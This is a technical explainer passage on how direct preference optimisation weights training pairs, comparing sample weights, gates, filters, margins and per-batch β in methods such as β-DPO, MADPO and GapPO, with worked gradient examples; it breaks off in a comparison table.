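# Sample weights and gates in preference optimisation for language models

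## How preference optimisation treats each training pair

Preference optimisation is a stage in training a language model, an AI system that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers apply it to a model that can already follow instructions, to make better responses more likely and worse ones less likely. Each training example, called a preference pair, contains a prompt and two responses. The chosen response is the one that a person or another model judged better, and the other is the rejected response.

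The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), dates from 2023, and *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) still describes it as a standard objective for training on a fixed set of comparisons. DPO applies the same loss function to every pair, although some labels are wrong, some comparisons are close calls and some responses are unlike anything the model would write. Many later methods therefore give some pairs more influence than others. Plain DPO itself treats pairs less uniformly than its single loss function suggests, so judging these methods requires knowing what it does with each pair.

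### From demonstrations to comparisons

Given a prompt x, a language model π assigns a probability π(y | x) to every response y. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, so it is tiny for any long response. Researchers therefore work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A 200-token response whose tokens average a log-probability of −1 has a log-probability of −200.

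Developers normally run supervised fine-tuning before training on comparisons. They collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of those responses. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) notes that this objective does not separate major errors from minor ones. In a summary, an invented fact and a badly chosen synonym both count only as departures from the demonstration. A comparison between two summaries provides some of the missing information about how serious the errors are.

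People can supply the comparisons, and so can a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number r(x, y) for quality. To learn such scores from comparisons, one needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

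The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, while a response that scores 1 higher than the other wins 73% of comparisons and one that scores 3 higher wins 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. Training a reward model means choosing parameters that make the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula.

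In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. A penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop are both avoidable. For any reward r, the language model that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form:

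π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the reference model, and Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it runs over all possible responses. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x),

and the last term is the same for both responses to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference of two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then put the model in training, π, in the place of π*. With y_w for the chosen response ("winner") and y_l for the rejected one ("loser"), define the implicit margin

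Δ = log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)].

It measures how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, counting from the reference model. The DPO loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(βΔ),

and training minimises its average over the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

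### The weight already inside the loss

What a pair does to the model depends on the gradient of its loss, the direction and size of the change it asks for in the parameters. The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which equals σ(−z). By the chain rule, the derivative of L with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ). The reference model is frozen, so only the terms with π contribute to the gradient of Δ, and the whole expression becomes

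∇L = −βσ(−βΔ) · [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)].

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front, βσ(−βΔ), scales the update. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert labels the sigmoid part "how wrong". This is a fair description, because the factor is near β when the implicit margin is strongly negative and near zero when it is strongly positive. For β = 0.1, the values are as follows.

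| Implicit margin Δ | βΔ | Loss | σ(−βΔ) | Coefficient βσ(−βΔ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.012 |

A pair with a margin of −20 thus has about 7.4 times the coefficient of a pair with a margin of 20. Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, small changes per token can produce a margin of 20. If both responses have 200 tokens, an average rise of 0.05 per token in one and an equal fall in the other is enough.

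DPO is therefore already a weighted method. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) rewrites its loss as a weight times the difference of the two log-probabilities. The weight is detached, which means the software treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is identical to DPO's.

At the start of training, the model and its reference are usually the same network, so Δ is 0 and the sigmoid is 0.5 for every pair, which gives all pairs the same weight. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) treated this as a defect. They trained a model once, then returned to the starting checkpoint and trained again with the first result as the reference, so that the weights differed between pairs from the first step. Average gains were 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 on Arena-Hard, two instruction-following benchmarks. But the new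 reference also changes the model that training pulls towards, so the gains cannot be attributed to the weights alone.

Because Δ compares the model with its reference, a pair can have a large positive margin while the model still ranks it wrongly. Suppose the reference gives the chosen response a log-probability of −130 and the rejected one −100, and training moves them to −120 and −110. The implicit margin is 20 and the coefficient has dropped to 0.012, but the model still finds the rejected response about 22,000 times more probable. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that this is common. On one validation set, Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, gave the chosen response the higher probability in only 42% of pairs, or 54% after correction for length. DPO rarely corrected a pair that the reference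 model had ranked wrongly. A small built-in weight therefore shows that the chosen response has gained considerable probability relative to the rejected one since training began, but not that the model ranks the pair correctly.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested an "unlikelihood" baseline without the coefficient, which raises log π(y_w | x) and lowers log π(y_l | x) with no factor that depends on the margin. When it was used to summarise Reddit posts, the two printed samples consisted almost entirely of the word "when", repeated over many lines. The only evidence is those samples and the team's remark that the outputs were generally meaningless. They left the baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its outputs were so poor, so there is no score to compare with DPO's.

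The formula explains the collapse. A log-probability has no lower limit, so a constant push against the rejected response can keep lowering its log-probability indefinitely. Under DPO the push fades, and at Δ = 100 the coefficient is below 0.00001. Removing the coefficient also removes the reference model from the gradient. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the push on a pair has to fade, and Rafailov and colleagues attributed the collapse to unconstrained minimisation of likelihood. It is much weaker evidence that DPO distributes weight well *among* pairs. Testing that would require a run in which all pairs share a single coefficient that shrinks at the same average rate as DPO's, and their baselines don't include one.

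### What the built-in weight leaves out

For a fixed β, the coefficient depends only on four log-probabilities, one for each of the two responses under each of the two models.

The margin and the coefficient do not establish whether the label is right. A strongly negative margin may mean that the model has something to learn or that the annotator picked the worse response, and the coefficient is the same in both cases. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO can therefore amplify wrong labels, and cites earlier estimates that 20–40% of preference data is noisy. Even careful raters often disagree. In one of the human comparisons in the original DPO paper, raters agreed with each other 65% of the time.

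Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much wrong labels harm training. They flipped a random share of the labels in about 20,000 comparisons and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the result. A reward model then compared its answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels. The model trained on flipped labels had a win rate of 45.9% with 10% of the labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%, where 50% would mean the two models were even.

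Partway through training, high loss can be a weak sign that a pair is mislabelled. Liang and colleagues work out an example in which 30% of labels are wrong and people prefer the better response 60% of the time. In this example, the model's predicted preferences must be within 4 percentage points of their final values before a correctly labelled pair is sure to have a lower loss than a mislabelled one.

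DPO also ignores how much better the preferred response is. As Amini and colleagues stress, it uses only the order of the two responses. Some annotation schemes ask whether a response is "significantly better" or only "slightly better", but both answers become the same label. If their margins are equal, a pair whose rejected response is toxic gets the same coefficient as a pair whose rejected response is only a little clumsy. Methods that add a margin inside the sigmoid, or vary β from pair to pair, are meant to address this problem.

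The coefficient also does not depend on whether the model would ever write the response, because each response enters only through the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the reference. A response with a log-probability of −150 under both models contributes nothing to Δ, and neither does one at −900, which the model would practically never produce. This matters because many datasets contain text from other models. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the objective has no explicit signal to promote a good response that appears in none of the pairs.

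Finally, a pair's influence does not depend on the other responses to the same prompt. If a developer samples six answers and five of them take nearly the same approach, preference optimisation does not give extra influence to pairs containing the sixth because it is rare, or reduce the influence of pairs built from the other five because they repeat each other.

### Score, weight, gate and filter

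Methods that try to supply this missing information use overlapping names for different techniques. Four terms distinguish these techniques, and the following pair illustrates the differences. The prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue, suitable for a ten-year-old. The chosen response explains it in plain words, while the rejected response is correct but full of physics vocabulary. A reward model scores them 2.0 and 1.2, respectively. Under the current model Δ = −20, so with β = 0.1 the built-in coefficient is 0.088.

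An *importance score* is a measurement meant to indicate how much the pair should matter, and by itself it has no effect on training. Here it could be the reward margin of 0.8, the difference between the two scores.

A *sample weight* is a non-negative number, computed from the score, that multiplies the pair's loss. One rule divides the pair's reward margin by the dataset's average margin. If the average is 1.6, a margin of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.5, which reduces the loss from 2.13 to 1.06 and the coefficient from 0.088 to 0.044. A developer who believes that models learn more from pairs with small margins could invert the fraction and get a weight of 2 from the same score. If weighting fails, the problem may therefore be the score or the rule that converts it into a weight.

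Some weights depend on the model's own probabilities, so the model could reduce its loss by shrinking a weight instead of improving the margin. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes how weighted preference optimisation (WPO) prevents this. WPO weights pairs to correct for the mismatch between borrowed data and the current model, and it detaches those weights so that no gradient flows through them.

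A *gate* is a coefficient, usually between 0 and 1, that lets through or suppresses all or part of the pair's update. With a gate of 0.25 on the rejected response only, the upward push on the plain explanation stays at 0.088, while the downward push on the technical one drops to 0.022. A sample weight can't do this because it scales both halves of the update by the same factor.

Gates differ in what they control. Cho and colleagues use the implicit margin to estimate how far a label looks correct, flipped or tied, and compute a gate from the largest of the three shares. In the method's simplest setting, shares of 60%, 30% and 10% give a gate of (0.6 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 0.4. This gate controls how far a corrected loss replaces the ordinary one, so a pair with a gate of 0 is still trained on at full strength, with plain DPO.

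A *filter* is a gate that takes only the values 0 and 1. Filtered DPO, as *PORT* (2026) describes it, drops every pair whose reward margin falls below a threshold. A threshold of 1.0 removes the sky pair but counts a pair with a margin of 1.01 in full. You can't tell from a method's name whether it filters. Liang and colleagues minimise a weighted loss in which each weight can take any value from 0 to 1 and the sum of the weights is fixed. They prove that the best solution sets every weight to 0 or 1, keeping the pairs with the lowest losses.

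The reliability weight of Luo and colleagues also runs from 0 to 1, but it is part of the label's probability, whereas a sample weight multiplies the loss. At 1 the pair trains as in DPO, and at 0 its label is reversed. At 0.5 the label carries no information, so the pair has no effect. For the sky pair, the coefficient is 0.044 with a sample weight of 0.5 and zero with a reliability weight of 0.5.

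## Where a weight can enter the objective

A designer who wants some pairs to count for more can change the DPO loss in several places. One formula covers most of the options:

L = −w log σ(βΔ − m).

With w = 1 and m = 0, this is plain DPO. The multiplier w is the sample weight. The required margin m shifts the loss curve, so that a pair with βΔ = m has the loss that plain DPO gives to a pair with Δ = 0. The gradient with respect to Δ has size wβσ(m − βΔ). A designer can vary w, β or m from pair to pair, or keep the formula and change how often training draws the pair.

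For a pair with β = 0.1 and Δ = 10, which training has already moved some way in the right direction, the gradient size is 0.1 × σ(−1), or about 0.027. The table shows how each change affects this pair and two others.

| Setting | Δ = −20 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.088 | 0.050 | 0.027 |
| w = 2 | 0.176 | 0.100 | 0.054 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.196 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| m = 1 | 0.095 | 0.073 | 0.050 |

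The multiplier doubles every entry. The margin has its largest effect on pairs the model already ranks correctly, because it delays the point at which their gradients shrink.

Doubling the coefficient β from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the gradient at Δ = 0 but slightly lowers it at Δ = 10. β appears in the gradient both as a factor in front and inside the sigmoid. At Δ = 0 the sigmoid is 0.5 whatever β is, so only the factor in front matters. At Δ = 10, doubling β takes the sigmoid from 0.27 down to 0.12, which more than cancels the doubling in front. Doubling β leaves the gradient unchanged where βΔ is about 0.88 before the doubling, or Δ = 8.8 for a β of 0.1. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives the same behaviour for a related loss that uses average log-probabilities per token and no reference model. In that loss, a larger β strengthens the updates on wrongly ranked pairs and makes updates on the other pairs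 fade sooner.

In some methods, lowering β makes the first update larger. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), for example, replaces DPO's log-sigmoid with a squared error, (Δ − 1/(2β))². *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that the gradient of this loss at Δ = 0 has size 1/β, so halving β doubles the first update, whereas in DPO it would halve it.

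Drawing a pair twice as often has the same average effect as giving it a weight of w = 2, at least while the model changes little between draws. But a weight of 10 produces one large step, while ten separate draws produce ten ordinary steps, with Δ recomputed before each. If the early draws raise Δ, the later ones have less effect. Sampling also saves the computation that a weighted loss uses on pairs with weights near zero.

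### Trade-offs and targets

A multiplier changes how much each pair counts relative to the others, while β and m change the target for each pair. Suppose four people compare responses A and B, and three prefer A. The dataset then contains the pair four times, with A as the chosen response in three and B in one. Let Δ be the implicit margin of A over B. Plain DPO reaches its lowest total loss when the model's predicted preference for A, σ(βΔ), is 75%, which means Δ is about 11 when β = 0.1.

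Giving the dissenting label a weight of 3 moves the optimum to Δ = 0. Giving all four labels a weight of 3 leaves it at 11, since only the ratio between weights matters. Doubling β keeps the predicted preference at 75% but halves the optimal Δ to 5.5. Requiring a margin of 1 on every label moves the optimum to about 18.

Most datasets have only one label per pair, so plain DPO has no finite optimum for a pair considered on its own. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, recounts the argument that if every label in the sample favours one response, the reward difference that best fits the data is infinite, so the loss keeps pushing Δ upwards. β and m still determine how large Δ must become before the sigmoid factor, which scales this push, falls to a given value. The factor falls to 0.27 at Δ = 10 in plain DPO, at Δ = 5 with β = 0.2 and at Δ = 20 with m = 1. With w = 2, it still reaches 0.27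 at Δ = 10.

These settings all act on Δ as a whole, unlike a gate on one response. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* notes that Δ can grow while both responses lose probability, provided the rejected one loses more.

### A margin for each pair: DPO with an offset

Amini and colleagues set m from the difference in quality between the two responses. They justify this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which σ(βΔ) is the probability that the chosen response has the higher reward after noise from a Gumbel distribution is added to both rewards. Subtracting the offset m gives σ(βΔ − m), the probability that the chosen response's noisy reward is higher by at least m.

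Their usual choice is m = log g, where g is the gap between the two responses' scores. The name "offset" suggests an extra demand, but the logarithm is negative whenever g is below 1, and such pairs face a weaker demand than in plain DPO. Substituting m = log g gives a gradient of size

β · g / (g + e^(βΔ)).

For the pair with Δ = 10, a score gap of 0.1 gives 0.004, a gap of 1 gives the plain DPO value of 0.027, and a gap of 6 gives 0.069. When βΔ is large, the expression is close to βg·e^(−βΔ), so the offset behaves like a sample weight equal to the score gap.

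How often m is negative depends on the scoring scale. In one experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored negative reviews between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. Two reviews with the same sentiment therefore had an m below −0.69, while two with opposite sentiments had an m between 0 and 0.69. The method differed most from DPO by giving near-ties less weight. In a summarisation experiment, people scored the summaries on a seven-point scale. Any two unequal whole-number scores differ by at least 1, so m was never negative.

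For the film reviews, the team trained models at 14 values of β and compared them on average reward and drift from the starting model. They picked out the runs that no other run beat on both counts. All of these runs used the offset with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% did with 7,500. In a similar experiment on reducing toxic text, all of the best runs used the offset with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs, but only 57% did with 10,000. The comparison is fairly strong because sweeping β shows that DPO could not have matched the results just by moving further from the starting model.

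The summarisation result is weaker. In direct comparisons on 100 prompts, the offset model won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time at five sampling temperatures (settings for how random the output is). With so few prompts, the standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62% differs clearly from 50%.

The team's ablations support using the logarithm. With it, the model reached a reward of about 0.8 at a drift of 0.4, measured as KL divergence, while the raw score difference needed a drift of about 1 for the same reward. The team also multiplied the offset by factors between 0 and 1, and found that larger offsets raise both reward and drift. Neither ablation gives every pair the same constant m, so they don't separate the benefit of having a margin from the benefit of matching it to the pair.

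### A coefficient for each batch: β-DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) varied β instead in *β-DPO*, after finding that the best value depends on the data. They used a public set of dialogues with an AI assistant, and a second version in which they replaced each rejected response with one from a small fine-tuned model. This widened the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33% on the original pairs, but a higher β helped on the wide-gap pairs.

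Their method computes one β for each batch, the group of pairs that the model processes in a single training step:

β_batch = β[1 + a(h̄ − h₀)].

Here h̄ is the batch's average implicit margin, h₀ is a threshold and a is a scaling factor. (Rho writes a as m, but m already stands for the required margin here.) Batches that the model already separates well get a larger β, so their push fades sooner.

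The rule sets no lower limit on β. With a = 0.6, h₀ = 0 and h̄ = −2, the bracket is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and a β of 0.1 becomes −0.02. A negative β reverses the update, so training lowers the probability of the chosen response and raises that of the rejected one. For a pair with Δ = −20, plain DPO pushes Δ up with a gradient of 0.088, whereas this rule pushes it down with a gradient of 0.008. The model therefore trains backwards on the batches it ranks worst, which lowers their margins further. How easily this happens depends on the definition of h̄. Rho averages Δ itself, so a mean Δ of −2 is enough, whereas Wu and colleagues average βΔ, which requires a mean Δ of −20.

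By default, Wu and colleagues let h₀ follow a moving average of the batch margins, so β turns negative only if a batch's margin falls well below those of recent batches. They also tested fixed thresholds from 0 to 10. At the start of training h̄ is 0, so a threshold of 10 would make β equal to −0.1 even with the smallest non-zero scaling factor they list, 0.2. Yet the run with that threshold had a win rate of about 57%, close to their best result. Their code probably stops β from falling below a positive floor, although the published algorithm doesn't include one. An implementation based on the formula alone would need to add this floor to ensure that β stays positive.

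β-DPO also contains a filter. At each step it keeps 80% of the batch, favouring pairs whose margins are close to the threshold. The win rates below, as judged by GPT-4 against the dataset's own chosen responses, separate the two parts.

| Model size | DPO | Dynamic β only | Filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 26.2% | 27.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 51.5% | 55.2% | 53.4% | 57.1% |

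For the smaller model most of the gain came from the filter, so the headline result is not evidence for dynamic β alone.

The team also tried a separate β for every pair, and it did badly. When 40% of the data consisted of wide-gap pairs, the win rate was 16.8%, compared with 29.2% for plain DPO and 34.9% for the batch rule. The results were similar for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model, using margins from an outside reward model. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 53.7% to 49.1% with a β for each pair and rose to 54.9% with a β for each batch. Wu and colleagues blame outliers. This is plausible given the formula, because single margins vary much more than batch averages and so produce extreme values of β more often.

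A shared β also has a drawback. Rho objects that it applies one compromise value to a batch that mixes easy and hard pairs. Rho's method, MADPO, instead computes a multiplier for each pair from a reward model's margin.

### Why weights can fade during training

Separate research, mostly on image classifiers, casts doubt on whether multipliers have any lasting effect in large networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), the effect had almost disappeared for most of the weights. The effect also faded when they flipped 5% of the labels, because the network was large enough to memorise the wrong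 labels.

This is because weights determine how a model trades off conflicting examples, and a model that can fit every example has no such trade-offs to make. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple version of this argument for linear classifiers. When a straight boundary can separate the two classes, long training with the logistic loss (the same −log σ as in DPO) leads to the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and copies don't move that boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) provides the formal theory, which Wang and colleagues describe as also covering non-linear networks.

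We can estimate roughly when this matters from the shape of the loss. For large z, −log σ(z) is close to e^(−z), and multiplying that by w is the same as subtracting log w from z. A weight of 2 therefore acts like a required margin of 0.69 in z, or 6.9 units of Δ when β is 0.1. That shift is large if typical values of Δ are around 10, but negligible if they are around 500.

The effect of a required margin therefore fades as training continues, as the multiplier's does, but the effect of a difference in β does not. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021) proves this for linear classifiers on separable data, using a loss with the same three adjustable parts. In the limit of long training, the multiplier and the additive margin have no effect on the boundary, but the factor inside the sigmoid still does. The factor's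 effect also reverses during training, because a larger factor acts like a larger weight at the start but leaves the example with a smaller margin at the end. Similarly, doubling β raised the gradient at Δ = 0 and lowered it at Δ = 10.

Real training runs stop before the limit, so the methods can rank differently in practice. On a version of the CIFAR-10 image dataset in which some classes had 100 times as many examples as others, Kini and colleagues measured accuracy averaged equally over the classes. It was 71.9% with the ordinary loss, 72.6% with multipliers, 79.6% with the factor inside the loss and 80.8% with additive margins, although in theory additive margins lose their effect in the limit.

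Reweighting mostly changes the order in which a model learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on two digits with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, it could distinguish the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it had learned all the distinctions by about step 70. Their simplified mathematical model uses a squared loss and reaches the same solution with or without weights. Switching from DPO to a squared loss such as IPO's would therefore not make the effect of weights permanent if the model can fit every target exactly.

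Whether this applies to preference training depends on how well the model fits the pairs and how long training lasts. A close fit is realistic. *Zephyr* (2023) reports that its 7-billion-parameter model reached perfect accuracy on the training pairs after one epoch of DPO. (Accuracy in DPO training normally means the share of pairs with a positive Δ, not the share ranked correctly.) The best model came from a longer run of three epochs.

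But three epochs is short by the standards of this research. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, long after the model had fitted the training set. Weights may therefore still matter in a typical DPO run, but their benefit may not survive many more epochs, so it is worth comparing weighted and unweighted runs at several checkpoints. When the same two responses have conflicting labels, as in the example with four annotators, the weights keep their effect however long training lasts, because no model can satisfy all the labels. The effect of weights should also fade less in smaller models, since *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier work in which weighting influenced small models more than large ones.

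In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored part of the weights' effect, but the size of that effect then depended partly on the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues replaced the logistic loss with one that falls off more slowly, and gained up to 9 percentage points over weighted cross-entropy on image data. When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, the predictions shifted permanently, and giving the remaining examples more weight did not reverse the shift. For pairs whose labels are probably wrong, a filter is therefore safer than a small weight if training will be long.

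### Computing and monitoring the weights

The code has to detach any weight that depends on the model being trained, as WPO does. Suppose a designer gives more weight to pairs when the model agrees with the label, by setting w = 2σ(βΔ). Writing p for σ(βΔ), the weighted loss is −2p log p, which peaks at p = 0.37 and falls to zero as p approaches either 0 or 1. For any pair below the peak, which with β = 0.1 means Δ below about −5.4, the model can reduce its loss by ranking the pair even worse. If w is detached, such pairs instead get a small push towards the correct ranking. The same applies to margins that depend on the model. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* describes α-DPO as detaching part of its adaptive margin.

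The next step is to divide the weights by their average, so that their mean is 1. Averaging over the whole dataset, or over a long running window, preserves differences between batches. Averaging within each batch keeps the total weight steady, but it makes a pair's weight depend on the other pairs in its batch, and a batch of only poor pairs counts as much as any other.

Even with a mean of 1, a few pairs can dominate. Take a batch of eight, with one weight of 4.5 and seven of 0.5. The weights add up to 8, and the first pair has 56% of the total. The effective sample size measures the cost:

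(Σw)² / Σw² = 8² / (4.5² + 7 × 0.5²) = 64 / 22 ≈ 2.9.

If the pairs' gradients are independent and equally noisy, the weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over about three pairs. The extra noise may be acceptable if the heavy pair is more informative, but it should be a deliberate choice. Clipping, which replaces any weight above a limit with the limit, reduces the concentration. A limit of 2 raises the effective sample size to 5.3. The mean weight is then 0.69, so the weights need normalising again, which raises the largest one to 2.9, above the nominal limit.

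It is better to log the effective sample size of w × σ(m − βΔ) than that of w alone, because DPO's built-in coefficient also varies across pairs. If the heavy pair has Δ = −20 and the other seven have Δ = 20, with β = 0.1 and m = 0, the effective sample size of the combined weights is 1.2, compared with 3.4 for plain DPO on the same batch.

Normalising matters because changing the mean weight acts like changing the learning rate. With simple gradient descent, doubling every weight is the same as doubling the learning rate. A weighted run can therefore beat plain DPO just because its weights raise a learning rate that was too low or lower one that was too high. The latter can happen with methods that only scale updates down. *GAW-PO* (2026), for instance, limits its weights on the tokens of the rejected response to between 0 and 1. A fair test needs a control run with the same mean weight.

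Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, partly hides the problem. For each parameter, it divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If every weight doubles from the first step, the numerator and denominator both double, and the update stays almost the same. They no longer cancel when the mean weight changes during the run, because the average of squares adjusts more slowly than the average of the gradient. With Adam's usual settings and an otherwise constant gradient, a sudden doubling makes the updates nearly 1.9 times as large after 40 steps, and still about 1.2 times as large after 1,000. At the batch size of 32 used for *Zephyr*, 1,000 steps cover 32,000 pairs, which is a large part of many preference datasets.

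Gradient clipping is another exception. It shrinks any gradient whose overall length exceeds a fixed limit, and it normally runs before Adam, so doubling the weights means more batches are clipped. Extra loss terms are also an exception. If the objective includes supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, for example, doubling the preference weights changes the balance between the two terms, and Adam cannot correct for that.

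## Weights based on the strength of the preference

The reward margin, the gap between the two responses' scores, is a natural first choice of importance score. Many preference datasets include these scores, so computing the margin often takes only a subtraction. Some researchers give pairs with small margins more weight because models can learn fine distinctions from them, while others give them less because annotators often choose the wrong response when the two are close in quality.

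The Bradley–Terry model gives reasons both for weighting wide-margin pairs more and for weighting close pairs more. At a true margin of 0.3, 57% of labels are correct, and at 3.6, 97% are. Wrong labels cancel correct ones, so at the start of training the average label pushes the model in the right direction about six times as hard at the wider margin. Ranking the wider pair wrongly also loses 12 times as much reward. However, the wider pair's label is almost certain in advance, so it provides little information about how far apart the responses are. The Fisher information measures this. For a margin h it is σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), which is 0.24 at 0.3 and 0.026 at 3.6, so the close comparison is about nine times as informative.

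### MADPO: a sharper target for close pairs

Rho designed MADPO, or margin-adaptive DPO (October 2025), to make a model learn more from subtle pairs and less from obvious ones. The developer first trains a reward model on the preference pairs and freezes it. For each pair, h is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, so a negative h means that the reward model disagrees with the label. (In β-DPO, h̄ stood for an average of implicit margins.) The size of h then determines a coefficient c:

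c = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / (1 + k·e^(λ(|h| − τ))), where k = (c_max − 1) / (1 − c_min).

The coefficient equals 1 when |h| is at the threshold τ. It rises towards c_max for smaller margins and falls towards c_min for larger ones, and λ sets how abrupt the change is. The sample weight is

w = σ(c·h) / σ(h) if h > −τ, and w = 1 if h ≤ −τ.

Finally, the developer trains the language model on the loss −w log σ(βΔ). The model is meant to learn a preference of strength c·h where it would learn one of strength h under plain DPO.

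If c_min = 0.5, c_max = 2, τ = 2 and λ = 1, then k = 2. With these values, for h = 0.3, c is 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + 2e^(−1.7)) = 1.60, so c·h is 0.48 and the weight is 0.618 / 0.574 = 1.08. For h = 3.6, c is 0.64, so c·h is 2.30 and the weight is 0.908 / 0.973 = 0.93.

These weights are close to 1 and barely matter for a single label. A pair with only one label has no finite target, whatever its weight. The target is c·h only when the average includes both possible labels of the pair. Suppose 1,000 people label a pair whose true margin is 0.3. About 574 of them favour the higher-scoring response, and each of those labels has a weight of 1.075. The other 426 labels have h = −0.3 and a weight of σ(−0.48) / σ(−0.3) = 0.90. The weighted counts are 618 and 382, so the model fits them best when σ(βΔ) = 0.618, which means βΔ = 0.48 = c·h.

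Rho's proof generalises this calculation. A label that agrees with the scores occurs with probability σ(h), and multiplying this by σ(c·h) / σ(h) gives σ(c·h). For the opposite label, the same step gives σ(−c·h), and the two results add up to 1. In a real dataset each pair usually has only one label, so the result holds only to the extent that the model treats similar pairs alike and averages over their labels. In practice, MADPO gives slightly more weight to labels that agree with the reward model and less to those that disagree with it.

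When h is below −τ, the formula would increase the weight of contradicted labels, although these are the ones most likely to be wrong. The weight would be 3.4 at h = −3.6 and 147 at h = −10. Rho therefore fixes the weight at 1 for h ≤ −τ, so these pairs train as in plain DPO. The weight doesn't jump at −τ, because c is 1 there.

This fix also removes most of the damping that MADPO is supposed to apply to obvious pairs. At a margin of 3.6, 1,000 labels would split into about 973 and 27. The weighted counts are 908 and 27, so the target is 3.53, only just below the original 3.6 and far above the c·h of 2.30. Rho proves only that the target falls as c falls. For positive h, the weight can't drop below 0.5, so the target can fall by at most log 2, or 0.69. For any c_min above 0, the weight also returns to 1 at very large margins and is already back to 0.96 at h = 6, whereas Rho describes it as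 settling at a small value.

Rho adds a theorem that bounds how much an inaccurate reward model can change the loss. The bound contains the factor 2 + e^(−4a) + e^(4a), where a is the largest absolute reward. For rewards between −3 and 3, the range in Rho's experiment, this factor is about 163,000, so the bound is too loose to be of much use for a dataset of ordinary size.

### GapPO: more weight for clear pairs

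*GapPO* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) weights each pair by the absolute difference between its two quality scores. In the paper's example, a pair scored 4.8 and 1.2 has a gap of 3.6, and a pair scored 3.2 and 2.9 has a gap of 0.3. Chang and colleagues argue that existing methods give both pairs the same gradient weight, which dilutes a clear signal with annotator noise. DPO does so only while the two pairs' implicit margins are equal. Because the gaps are simple to calculate, the rule is easy to compare with MADPO's.

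| | Gap of 0.3 | Gap of 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| MADPO coefficient c | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| MADPO weight, reward model supports the label | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| MADPO weight, reward model contradicts the label | 0.90 | 1 |
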